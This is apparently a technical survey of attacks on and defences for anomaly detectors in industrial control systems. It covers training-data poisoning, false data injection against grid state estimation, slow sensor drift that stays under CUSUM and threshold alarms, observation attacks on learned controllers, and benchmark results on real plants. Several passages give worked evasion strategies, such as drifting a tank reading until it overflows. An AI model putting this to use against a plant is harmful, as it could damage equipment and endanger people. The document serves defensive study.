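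Detectors sometimes need retraining, but each retraining gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the training data. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes two recordings from the same water testbed that differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer one until it was retrained. Suppose a detector tolerates a 3 cm error in a tank level, and an attacker adds another 2 cm before each monthly retraining. If every new model treats the shifted level as normal, the reading is 20 cm wrong after ten months, although no single step was large enough to cause an alarm.

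False readings can also get into the data by accident, for example when an engineer exports a day's data as normal operation without noticing a fault. In deliberate poisoning, an attacker chooses the size and timing of the false readings to create a particular blind spot. This can do far more harm than the same number of accidental errors, so a test with random errors is weak evidence of how much harm a deliberate attack could do.

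### A threshold learned from contaminated data

Suppose the residual on a tank level, this time with its sign, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 cm in normal operation. Engineers set the alarm limits at three standard deviations either side of the mean, so at −3 and +3 cm. Now suppose that 5% of the training readings come from an unnoticed manipulation with a residual of exactly +10 cm:

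mean = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 cm

variance = 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 10² − 0.5² = 5.7 cm²

limits = 0.5 ± 3 × √5.7 = −6.7 cm and +7.7 cm

A false shift of 6 cm would have set off the original alarm but now goes undetected in either direction. The damage depends on how the engineers calculate the alarm limit, and the table compares three methods. The median method replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median.

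| Contaminated share | Mean + 3 standard deviations | 99.5th percentile of residual size | Median method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 cm | 2.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 1% | 4.3 cm | 10.0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 5% | 7.7 cm | 10.0 cm | 3.3 cm |
| 10% | 10.4 cm | 10.0 cm | 3.6 cm |

The percentile method fails when manipulated readings make up more than 0.5% of the data, because the limit then falls on those readings. The median method still works well in this case, but it fails if the model has learned to expect the false level, because the residual then disappears.

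In *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025) simulated poisoning in data from 200 household electricity meters by having 30% of the meters report too little consumption for a month. The lower limit fell, as expected, but the upper limit also rose.

Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee reduce the influence of extreme training values on the limit by changing the penalty for errors. For an error of 10 units, the squared-error penalty, s²/2, is 50. The Huber penalty, which grows only in proportion to large errors, is 9.5 if large errors begin at 1 unit. The Cauchy penalty, which grows logarithmically, is about 4.6. They derive that the Huber penalty is better against weak poisoning and the Cauchy penalty is better against strong poisoning. However, genuine peaks also lose influence, so false alarms can increase in a system that has not been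 poisoned.

### Poison that must not raise an alarm

Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoning of detectors whose thresholds stay fixed. The attacker tries to change the values that the model predicts so that a planned attack will later look normal. Each detector was an autoencoder that monitored a few related channels, such as a tank's level, its inflow and the state of a pump.

The attacker controls one sensor, and the PLC receives the same false value as the detector. This is a tighter restriction than in most evasion studies. On the other hand, the attacker knows the model and the retraining schedule. Retraining uses only readings that caused no alarm, so the poison has to get past the current detector first. The researchers write the problem as

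choose poison P to minimise loss(planned attack, w\*)

where w\* are the model weights after training on the clean data and P, subject to

residual(P) ≤ τ and residual(normal data) ≤ τ

The second condition matters because a model that has changed too much raises alarms during normal operation, which engineers would investigate. Kravchik and colleagues solved the problem in two ways. One method moves the false readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack and takes smaller steps whenever an alarm sounds. The other calculates how each poisoned reading would change the trained model.

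Two poisoning methods were tested on seven of SWaT's staged attacks, to see whether they could hide the attacks from detectors with four different window lengths. Of the 28 combinations, the step-by-step method succeeded in 25 and the gradient method in 20. When the step-by-step method succeeded, it needed between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences. Both methods also worked in most tests on two BATADAL attacks and one WADI attack.

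These success rates probably overstate the danger to a well-tuned detector. The thresholds were 0.2 for most attacks and 0.1 for three, with each channel scaled to a range of 1. Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.05 would still have caused no false alarms on SWaT. Stricter thresholds made poisoning slower or impossible. They also had to recreate the attacks by altering normal data, because the true tank levels during SWaT's staged attacks are unknown.

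Poisoning can take a long time. On artificial wave-shaped signals, one attack needed 106 poisoned sequences, each covering two cycles of the signal, while the original training set was only as long as ten sequences. If a tank took an hour to fill and drain, the attacker would have to falsify its level readings for almost nine days. In that time, an operator might notice, or the process might drift and make the poisoned data useless.

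The attacker's knowledge of the model also mattered. Poisoned data prepared for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 tests. The convolutional network was not immune, however, because the poisoned data reduced its residual by about as much as the autoencoder's.

### What changed when the process could react

Kravchik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman Process, in which 20 controllers act on the sensor readings. The planned attacks falsified one flow reading for two to three hours to force a shutdown.

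The controllers reacted to the poison as if it were a real disturbance. They moved valves, which caused abrupt changes on channels the attacker had not touched, and those changes set off the detector. The poison also altered the state of the plant, so the planned attack could shut it down at a lower strength than before, or the poison itself could stop the plant too early.

To deal with this, the researchers needed two more models, one to predict how the other channels would respond and one to predict whether the plant would shut down. They also abandoned the gradient method because its results were too erratic. With these changes, the step-by-step method worked for all four planned attacks.

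| Planned attack | Poisoned sequences | Alerts without poison | Alerts with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed reading too high | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Separator flow reading too high | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| Separator flow reading too low | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Separator flow reading fixed | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late for operators to respond. But the attacker had a large advantage, because the shutdown predictors relied on between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. Nobody could practise that often on a real plant without being noticed, so an intruder would need an accurate simulator of the plant.

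### A hidden trigger in the training data

Poisoning can be easier if the attacker does not have to plan the later attack in advance. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) added samples to BATADAL's training data that combined ordinary sensor readings with pump and valve states that never occur together. The detector learned to accept these combinations. When an attacker later reports one of them, the detector tends to classify the data as normal whatever the sensors show.

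Corrupting the training data reduced the detector's average recall across 14 staged attacks from 0.58 to 0.19. This was the best result for the attacker that the researchers observed, and it depended on the random selection of training samples. When the attacker could use only the pumps and valves of one PLC, average recall was still 0.52. The attacker needs access to the training set, which an insider or a contractor who trains the model would have, and must later be able to falsify the data sent to the detector.

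Walita and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier poisoning results on BATADAL but could not match their performance. Using the original SWaT setup, they tested whether poison designed for one attack also hid others. It did in 26 of 42 combinations, but 12 of these 26 involved two gradual attacks that every poisoned model missed, so the evidence for a wider blind spot is weaker than the total suggests.

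### Eleven detectors trained on attack readings

In August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compared 11 detectors on SWaT after contaminating their training data. It used three methods:

- adding randomly chosen attack readings as if they were normal
- adding the attack readings closest to the average normal reading
- adding random noise to some of the normal readings

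The first method resembles an accident such as a missing label, although a careless insider could produce the same result. The second is a simple form of deliberate poisoning, and the third could represent a faulty export or tampering with the historian. Kravchik and colleagues calculated the most damaging readings for a particular model, which none of these methods does.

The contaminated readings amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the clean training set. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with clean training data and in its worst test. The worst scores are calculated from the published losses.

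| Detector | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram-based score | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.75 | 0.57 |
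| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data had the largest drops in score. Adding 1% of random attack readings to the training data cut the nearest-neighbour score from 0.85 to 0.34 and the recurrent autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44. At their worst, three detectors scored about 0.2, which a detector could get on this data by flagging every reading.

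Much of the difference comes from how the detectors use their training data. A nearest-neighbour detector compares a new reading with individual training readings, so a few attack readings are enough to make similar attacks look normal. PCA and the histogram method summarise the whole training set, so corrupting 1% of it changes the summary very little. The isolation forest's performance did not drop at all, but it missed 42% of attack readings even with clean training data, so stability alone is not enough. PCA and the support vector machine offered the best compromise between stability and detection.

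This ranking applies mainly to accidental contamination. The paper cites 2009 work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing how deliberate poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors in particular. The small effect of random noise is also limited evidence about deliberate poisoning, because independent errors largely cancel out, whereas a steady false drift does not.

The test may overstate the losses in one way and understate them in another. For ten of the detectors, the researchers split the recording at random, so the readings added to the training data came from the same staged attacks as the test readings. At 1%, they added about one reading for every 20 seconds of recorded attack. The losses therefore apply when the same sabotage is already in the training data, and the detectors might still catch a new kind. But the researchers reset every threshold using clean, labelled data that included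 attacks. Few plants have such data, and a threshold learned from contaminated records could make the losses worse.

### Checks on the training data

An operator should be able to trace each training record to its source and see who has changed it. Digital signatures and restricted write access to the historian make later tampering harder. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* calls for such integrity controls but does not test any. These controls would not stop the attack by Kravchik and colleagues, in which the sensor's value is already false when the PLC records it.

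Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, screen training data automatically by training an autoencoder for ten rounds and discarding records whose reconstruction fluctuates unusually. This raised detectors' F1 scores by 11.2% on average and usually kept at least 90% of the normal records. The method worked poorly when contamination was heavy, and it also removed records from clean data. In a plant, it could remove records of rare but legitimate start-ups, and the detector would then report later start-ups as attacks. The tests used network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images, but no plant sensor data.

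Zhang and colleagues reduce the influence of suspicious records instead of deleting them. Their method raised the F1 scores of three existing detectors by 0.01 to 0.02 on SWaT and by 0.02 to 0.06 on the eBay data, where they had found more contamination. Neither cleaning study tested anomalies designed to evade the cleaning. Gradual poisoning is harder to handle because each step has to look normal to the current detector.

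Comparison with an older baseline addresses gradual poisoning more directly. In the example with monthly retraining, the readings differ from the current model's predictions by only 2 cm, but would differ by 20 cm from those of a model kept unchanged from the start. Genuine ageing can produce the same disagreement, so engineers would need an independent measurement, such as a manual level check, to decide which model is right. The studies by Kravchik and Walita did not test this comparison. For pumps and valves, it can simply be a list of combinations that are absent from the original training data. Only 88 of the 4,096 possible combinations occur in BATADAL's original training data, so the added ones would stand out in such a list.

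Before putting a retrained detector into service, the operator can test it on attack data that have never been in the historian. The August 2026 results suggest that such a test would expose severe contamination, since several F1 scores fell by more than half. The choice of measure matters because accuracy can change little while recall drops. In the study by Walita and colleagues, the hidden trigger reduced accuracy on the ordinary test set only from 94% to 92%, but recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. A test on normal data alone would be even less useful against the poison by Kravchik and colleagues, because that poison must not cause false alarms on normal data.

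Kravchik and colleagues also tested running two detectors with different window lengths and raising an alarm if either one reacted. On artificial signals, hiding a moderately large attack took 8 poisoned sequences against one detector and 5 against the other, but 62 against both. Using both detectors gives the operator more time to notice the manipulation, but it did not prevent the poisoning.

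## How much physical harm a hidden attack can do

An attack that escapes a detector causes damage only if a controller or an operator acts on the false data and the process then reaches a dangerous state before a safety system or an inspection intervenes. Most benchmarks test only whether an attack escapes the detector, so their success rates are of little use for estimating how likely the later steps are.

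### From a false reading to damage

The physical harm depends on where the false value goes. If it reaches only a fault-diagnosis model, the harm comes from a missed repair or an undetected separate attack. If it reaches a PLC running a feedback loop, the PLC moves equipment to correct a deviation that does not exist, and continues for as long as the reading stays wrong.

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* demonstrates this on the Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP) with the controllers running. A sensor attack drove the reactor pressure past 3,000 kPa in about two hours. The paper says that such a pressure could make the reactor explode, but a working safety system would probably stop the plant first. According to *Identifying Vulnerabilities of Industrial Control Systems using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimisation* (2020), TEP has shutdown limits separate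 from its normal operating limits, and the plant stops automatically when it reaches one. To cause an explosion, the attacker would also have to disable the shutdown system or falsify its pressure reading.

A shutdown that lasts for days is still expensive, but it also reveals the attack, as *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) points out, and the operator can then fix the weakness. An attacker who wants to remain in the plant may prefer to reduce its efficiency a little every hour. Some tests would miss this harm. For example, *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) tested attacks on all relevant TEP sensors under two control strategies but judged severity by whether the plant stayed available.

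Large processes also react slowly. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) describes a simulated attack that closed the valve for one of TEP's feeds ten hours into the run. The flow dropped abruptly, but the plant ran for at least another 7 hours and 43 minutes before a low liquid level shut it down, which would have given engineers most of a shift to react. However, an ordinary loss of feed produced almost the same flow readings, so they might have looked for a fault and failed to remove the intruder.

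Slow reactions help the defender only if somebody notices the attack. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same hours to push the process further. The possible harm therefore depends on how far a reading can differ from the true value before an alarm sounds.

### False data that leave the residual unchanged

Some detectors set no limit on the error at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the method that grid operators use to estimate the state of a power network. As in the earlier power-grid example, the readings from *m* meters are

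z = Hx + e

where *x* holds *n* unknown quantities such as voltage angles, *H* describes the network and *e* holds the meters' errors. The operator calculates the estimate that best fits the readings:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. An alarm sounds if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ.

The attacker now chooses any error *c* and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes

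(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual stays the same however large *c* is.

If two equally weighted level gauges on one tank read 2.00 m and 2.02 m, the estimated level is 2.01 m and each residual is 0.01 m. If an attacker adds 0.50 m to both readings, the estimate rises to 2.51 m and the residuals do not change. If the attacker adds 0.50 m to only the first reading, the estimate is 2.26 m and each residual rises to 0.24 m.

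An attacker who controls *k* meters needs an error *c* for which Hc is zero at every other meter. That gives m − k conditions on *n* unknowns, so a solution always exists if *k* is greater than m − n. For the two gauges, m − n is 1, so the attacker needs both. On a simulated grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, this rule guarantees success only if the attacker controls more than about 820 meters. But Liu and colleagues found that ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity, because each quantity affects only the meters near it and the attacker doesn't need to change the rest.

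The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The equations are linear. Liu and colleagues used a simplified model of the grid that ignores reactive power.
- The attacker knows *H*, which is usually hard to obtain.
- The attacker can alter all the necessary meters before the operator calculates the estimate.
- The detector checks one set of readings at a time and does not compare it with earlier ones.

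The simulations show that the estimate can be wrong without triggering an alarm. They do not show how the grid's controls would respond to the wrong estimate, so they do not measure physical damage.

The last assumption matters most in a process plant, where the present state largely determines the next one. A tank level cannot jump by half a metre in a second, so a detector that predicts each reading from the previous ones would catch such a jump. An attacker facing such a detector has to introduce the error gradually.

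### How fast a false level can drift

Suppose a PLC holds the level in a tank at 2.00 m, and the tank has a floor area of 10 m². An attacker subtracts another 1 mm from the reading every second before it reaches the PLC. The PLC lets in an extra 0.01 m³/s, which raises the true level by 1 mm a second and keeps the reading at 2.00 m.

A one-step predictor uses the last reading and the flows to predict the next reading. It predicts a rise of 1 mm, but the reading does not change, so the residual is 1 mm. If the detector allows a residual of 1 mm, no alarm sounds. Each prediction starts from the last false reading, so the residual stays at 1 mm while the gap between the true level and the reading grows. After 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, the true level is 3.00 m and the reading is still 2.00 m.

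If a separate float switch closes the inlet at 2.80 m, the water reaches it after 800 seconds, and the attack causes an interruption rather than an overflow. If the high-level trip instead uses the same false reading as the PLC, it never acts, and a tank with its rim at 3.20 m overflows after 20 minutes. In this example, the detector has no effect, and the outcome depends entirely on whether the switch is independent of the false reading.

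An independent balance check can expose the attack early or force the attacker to slow it down. Over one second, the noise of a level gauge can be as large as the change in level, so the one-step detector needs a generous tolerance. Over a minute, the rise calculated from the flow meters is 60 mm, which is much larger than the noise. With the tolerance from the earlier tank example, 0.001 m³/s or 6 mm a minute, the check exposes the attack the first time it runs. An attacker who knows about the check can avoid detection by slowing the drift to 0.1 mm a second, but the water then takes 2 hours and 13 minutes to reach the float switch. The check works only if the attacker cannot falsify the flow meters too.

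A cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) also uses memory, but it adds up the residuals themselves:

S₀ = 0

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b)

An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds τ. Engineers set the allowance *b* slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so *S* keeps returning to zero. With b = 0.3 mm and τ = 10 mm, the steady residual of 1 mm adds 0.7 mm per second and triggers the alarm after 15 seconds. An attacker who knows both settings can raise *S* to 10 mm at once and then add a residual of 0.3 mm every second without triggering the alarm.

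| Check | Fastest hidden drift | Time for the water to reach 2.80 m |
|---|---|---|
| One-step limit of 1 mm | 1 mm/s | 13 minutes |
| CUSUM with b = 0.3 mm and τ = 10 mm | 10 mm at once, then 0.3 mm/s | 44 minutes |
| Balance check that tolerates 0.001 m³/s | 0.1 mm/s | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Second level gauge that the attacker cannot alter, with a tolerance of 50 mm | Stops at 50 mm | Never |

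The first three checks limit only the speed of the drift, but the second gauge limits its total size because it measures the true level again each time.

### Hidden impact and false alarms

Recall is useless for comparing detectors against an attacker who adapts to every threshold, because it is always zero. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a measure with two other quantities. One is the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time. The other is the expected time between false alarms:

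time between false alarms ≈ length of a test without attacks / number of false alarms

For each threshold, the engineer calculates how much hidden deviation the detector allows and the time between false alarms, then plots one against the other. A detector is better if it allows less hidden deviation for the same time between false alarms. The deviation is in physical units, such as metres of water, so an operator can compare it with a trip limit.

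Detectors with memory do clearly better under this measure. A hidden attacker can add τ at every step against a simple threshold, but only *b* per step against CUSUM once the sum has reached its limit. τ is larger because it has to exceed nearly all the random errors in normal operation, whereas *b* only has to exceed their average. Most of the detectors that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had no memory.

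A test on a tank in the SWaT water-treatment testbed compared a simple threshold with CUSUM. The PLC closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker needs to hide a gap of 0.3 m. The false reading rose more slowly than the water. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the simple threshold could prevent an overflow only at settings that caused very many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes, which is a real improvement, but eight to nine false alarms a day is still a lot for a single tank.

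Results for acidity on the same testbed were less reassuring. A pump doses acid to keep the pH near 7, and water below pH 5 damages the membranes and pipes. CUSUM caught every simple attack on this stage, but an attacker who adapted to it could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes if the detector used a linear model of the process. With a detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. No model prevented the damage if the attacker had enough time. The published comparison covers only detector settings that produce a false alarm about every two minutes or more often.

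The harm also depends on the type of controller. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attack on the actuators that regulate the frequency of a power grid. A proportional controller, which reacts only to the current error, left the frequency permanently wrong. A controller with an integral term, which also adds up past errors, brought it back to 60 Hz. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. The integral term made no difference to the long-term effect of false sensor readings, because the controller was adding up errors calculated from those readings.

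*Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) tested hidden sensor attacks on a real process with an attacker who knew the internal state of the controller and detector. Integral action increased the attack's impact but prevented it from staying hidden. The experiment also confirmed that detectors with memory reduce the impact.

All these limits assume that the attacker avoids every alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes a looser definition, in which an attack counts as hidden if it barely changes the alarm rate. Operators used to eight false alarms a day may not notice if an attack causes some of the alarms, so the real limit could be higher than calculated. The calculation also fails if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. As Urbina and colleagues note, the attacker can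 then report exactly what the detector expects while moving the process anywhere.

### Choosing thresholds by their consequences

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* applied a similar idea to learned detectors on TEP. The researchers simulated 72 hours of operation from each of 20 starting conditions, then trained models to predict five critical readings, including reactor pressure and the level in the stripper, a column that purifies the product. The attacker knew the whole system and tried to shift one of these readings without being detected.

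The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression, but they often allowed much larger hidden shifts. A more accurate network can still have directions in which a false reading and its prediction move together.

The researchers then changed the thresholds of the linear detectors. They lowered the threshold for the stripper level, where a hidden attack could do the most harm, and raised it for the reactor temperature, where it could do the least. This greatly reduced the worst shift a hidden attack could cause, without increasing the total false alarm rate, which they had set to about one an hour. Operators can do the same with an existing detector if they know which channels matter most.

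These results measure how far the readings moved, not how the plant responded. The run that reached 3,000 kPa illustrates the danger of sensor attacks in general, but the paper does not report that it evaded the detectors. Together, the two results do not show that a hidden attack took the reactor to that pressure.

*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) presents a method meant to warn operators of a possible hidden attack before it causes damage. The paper tests the method on a TEP simulation with limits such as 2,895 kPa for reactor pressure and 150 °C for reactor temperature. A warning tied to such limits is useful because it shows operators how much time they may have left.

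### Learned controllers that act on false readings

The controllers described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. Reinforcement learning instead trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, studied what happens when such a controller receives false observations. They used a model called the state-adversarial decision process, which has three parts:

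| Step | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | ŝ = ν(s), with ŝ in B(s) | The attacker ν replaces the true state *s* with a false one from the permitted set B(s) |
| Action | a = π(ŝ) | The controller π chooses its action from the false state |
| Result | s′ ~ p(s′ \| s, a) | The process moves on from the true state |

In the tank example, *s* is a level of 2.10 m, ŝ is a reading of 2.00 m and *a* is a wider valve opening. The set B(s) serves as the perturbation budget.

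If the controller no longer changes, the attacker can treat the controller and process together as one environment and use reinforcement learning too, with a reward that is the negative of the controller's. This method needs many practice runs but no access to the controller's internals. It can find attacks that give up a little reward now for more later, which a search that treats each reading separately would miss.

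Zhang and colleagues first tried the attack on a small grid in which an agent must reach a target and avoid traps. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one square, which was enough to make it run into a trap repeatedly. The agent chose its actions from a simple table, without a neural network, so smoothing a network's response would not have removed the weakness. On simulated walking robots, earlier attacks had cut the reward by more than 90%, while the learned attacker made the robots move backwards.

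As a defence, the researchers alternated between training the controller and training the attacker. A controller with a memory of past observations often did better than one without, because a single false observation can look normal even when a series of them does not fit the controller's own actions. CUSUM has the same advantage over a simple threshold.

Nearly all the evidence on learned controllers comes from robots or toy tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the grid and four simulated robot tasks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also concerns robots. *Baiting AI* notes that several earlier studies of learned attacks on physical systems ran only in simulation.

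The numbers from the robot tests are not a reliable guide to a plant. A robot can fall over in a fraction of a second, whereas TEP took hours to shut down. The attacker in the robot tests also did not have to evade a separate detector and, unlike an intruder in a real plant, could practise as often as necessary. But plants share the basic weakness, because any controller that acts on a false state can push the true state in the wrong direction.

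Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, used a system closer to a process plant, a simplified linear model of TEP with eight state variables and four inputs. They used it to test a controller that updates itself at every step. The attacker either disturbed the process directly or cancelled the controller's commands for a time. They proved that the controller's extra cost, compared with the best fixed controller chosen in hindsight, grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

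This result does not cover false readings, because the controller always received the true state. The controller was also not a neural network. A low extra cost does not guarantee that the pressure stays below a shutdown limit.

### Shields

A shield lets a learned controller run normally but hands over to a safer controller when the process appears to be in danger. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built one in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*. They first searched for small changes to the state that later made the controller break a safety rule. They then trained a detector to recognise the dangerous states and a fallback controller to return the process to safety.

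The tests covered 20 controllers for simulated robots, a pendulum, groups of cars, a helicopter and an F-16 fighter jet. Depending on the controller, the search found a safety violation in 0.3 to 15% of its attempts, while random changes caused violations in at most 6%. The shield's success rate against the attacks was 100% on the pendulum, the cars and the helicopter, and lowest, at 82.6%, on a four-legged robot.

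However, the attack changed the real state, as a bump in the ground or a gust of wind would, and the shield received accurate readings of it. If someone falsifies a plant's readings, a shield that uses the same readings may not detect the attack. Even if it does react, the fallback controller will act on false data. A shield for a plant would therefore need its own instruments, like the float switch on the tank.

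The fallback also has to be safe when the alarm is false. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which a controller stopped using its sensor readings after an alarm and relied on a prediction of the process instead. The designers checked that a false alarm could never drive the system into an unsafe state. A shield that shuts down the plant meets this requirement more easily, but it lets an attacker stop production simply by setting off the alarm.

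### The bound claimed for ConfGuard

Arunkumar and colleagues derive a formula for how far a hidden attack can shift a remaining-life estimate without being detected by ConfGuard, their check against a machine's own history. ConfGuard takes the last estimates it accepted, 30 in the main tests, and subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since. The median of the results is the anchor *A*. A separate rule allows estimates near the cap of 125 cycles to stay level.

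Suppose the correct input would give an estimate *f*, and the attack raises it by Δ. The monitor sends the case to a human exactly when the new estimate exceeds the anchor by more than a tolerance τ:

f + Δ − A > τ

A hidden attack can therefore raise the estimate by at most

Δ = (A − f) + τ

If the anchor is 22 cycles, the tolerance is 20 and the correct estimate is 20, the attacker can raise the estimate by up to 22 cycles, to 42. ConfGuard's decision rule recommends no action only when the estimate is above about 88 cycles, so this one false estimate cannot make the failing engine look healthy. If the only check were that the estimate lies between 0 and 125, the attacker could raise it by 105 cycles. A similar formula limits how far the attacker can lower the estimate.

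The proof is a short rearrangement, and the strength of the bound depends on its assumptions:

- The attacker cannot change the prediction model, the calibration data, the thresholds or the monitor's code.
- The accepted history is still correct when the attack starts.
- Without a repair, remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle.

The last condition has no direct equivalent for a tank level or a temperature, because either can rise or fall. For these variables, the limit would have to come from a mass or energy balance.

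ConfGuard also limits false alarms. The operator chooses a rate ρ, and on average the monitor sends at most that share of a healthy machine's unaltered estimates to a human. This requires complete records from at least 1/ρ − 1 comparable machines, which is 19 for a rate of 5% and 99 for 1%. The guarantee is an average, so one machine can have many more false alarms, and the guarantee no longer applies if operating conditions change.

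The table shows the share of cases in which a one-time hidden attack could cause a wrong decision, first with a simple range check and then with ConfGuard.

| Data | Failing machine appears healthy | Healthy machine receives a maintenance order | Unaltered estimates sent to a human by ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated engines, one operating condition | 15.1% / 0% | 52.9% / 4.6% | 2.7% |
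| 248 simulated engines, six operating conditions | 80.8% / 9.9% | 22.1% / 3.8% | 3.0% |
| One air-production unit of the Porto metro | 50.0% / 18.3% | 99.8% / 10.4% | 7.5% |

Only the metro unit provides real machine data, and it had two failures, too few for the false-alarm guarantee. Its tolerance was 2.5 days, larger than the 2-day threshold for urgent maintenance, so the bound held but was too loose to protect the maintenance decision reliably.

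As with the drifting tank level, the bound limits the change at each step but not the total, so it does not stop the patient attacker described earlier. By the paper's calculation, the attacker needs about four steps to move a healthy engine's estimate from the 125-cycle cap to a level that triggers a false maintenance order. That calculation fits a rule that orders maintenance when the lower end of the estimate's range falls below 25 cycles, but the printed rule uses the upper end. Anyone reproducing the results should check which rule the code uses.

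Resetting the anchor at a physical inspection helps only if inspections are frequent. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the patient attack succeeded in 48.0% of healthy cases, down from 63.8%. With one every 50 cycles, it succeeded in 65.5%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine and the monitor had to accept a wider range.

An attacker can also stop hiding and trigger the monitor deliberately. In the tests, this sent 96.1% of cases to a human, enough to overwhelm the maintenance planners. Arunkumar and colleagues offer no defence against this attack, although so many alarms would at least reveal that something was wrong.

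## Tests on real plant equipment

Most reported detection rates come from simulators or small testbeds that researchers built to attack. An operator needs to know whether those rates hold on equipment used for other purposes, with noisy instruments and controllers that react to every change. Few studies have checked this, and the two most useful comparisons appeared in 2026.

### High scores on the simulator

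The Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP) has become an easy test for ordinary faults. In *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) ran 27 neural-network detectors on it, and all of them scored above 0.9 on F1. One was a baseline with an untrained network, which scored 0.933, exactly the same as seven other methods. A detector that flags every reading would also score 0.933 if seven eighths of the readings were faulty, so some of these detectors may have learned very little.

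*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 neural and four classical detectors on TEP and on a real pilot plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant has two distillation columns with 34 sensors and actuators and ran in three scenarios with different chemicals. Its faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator errors. Some occurred naturally, and the researchers induced others.

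The average F1 score was 0.859 on TEP but 0.532 on the plant, and no detector exceeded 0.718 in any scenario. Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the lower scores on the plant. Sensor noise was 5 to 20 times as high as in the simulation. Real faults developed gradually, whereas TEP's faults appear as sudden steps and then persist. The plant's controllers also compensated for the faults, so a temperature problem might show up only in a flow rate or the heating power.

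Part of the drop arises simply because the F1 score depends on how common faults are. Faulty readings made up 25%, 41% and 36% of the plant's three test sets. Flagging every reading would give ordinary F1 scores of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.53, while the detectors averaged 0.43, 0.54 and 0.63. The comparison is rough, because Hartung and colleagues scored whole intervals instead of single readings. Still, it suggests that the typical detector was barely useful on two of the three datasets, and that the high scores on TEP partly reflect how many of its readings are faulty.

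### The same attacks on two processes

The pilot-plant study used ordinary faults rather than attacks. The faults also differed between processes, so the results cannot separate the effect of real data from the effect of different faults. In October 2026, Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, addressed both problems by applying the same simulated attacks to TEP, which has 53 channels, and to a real sodium test loop, which has 143.

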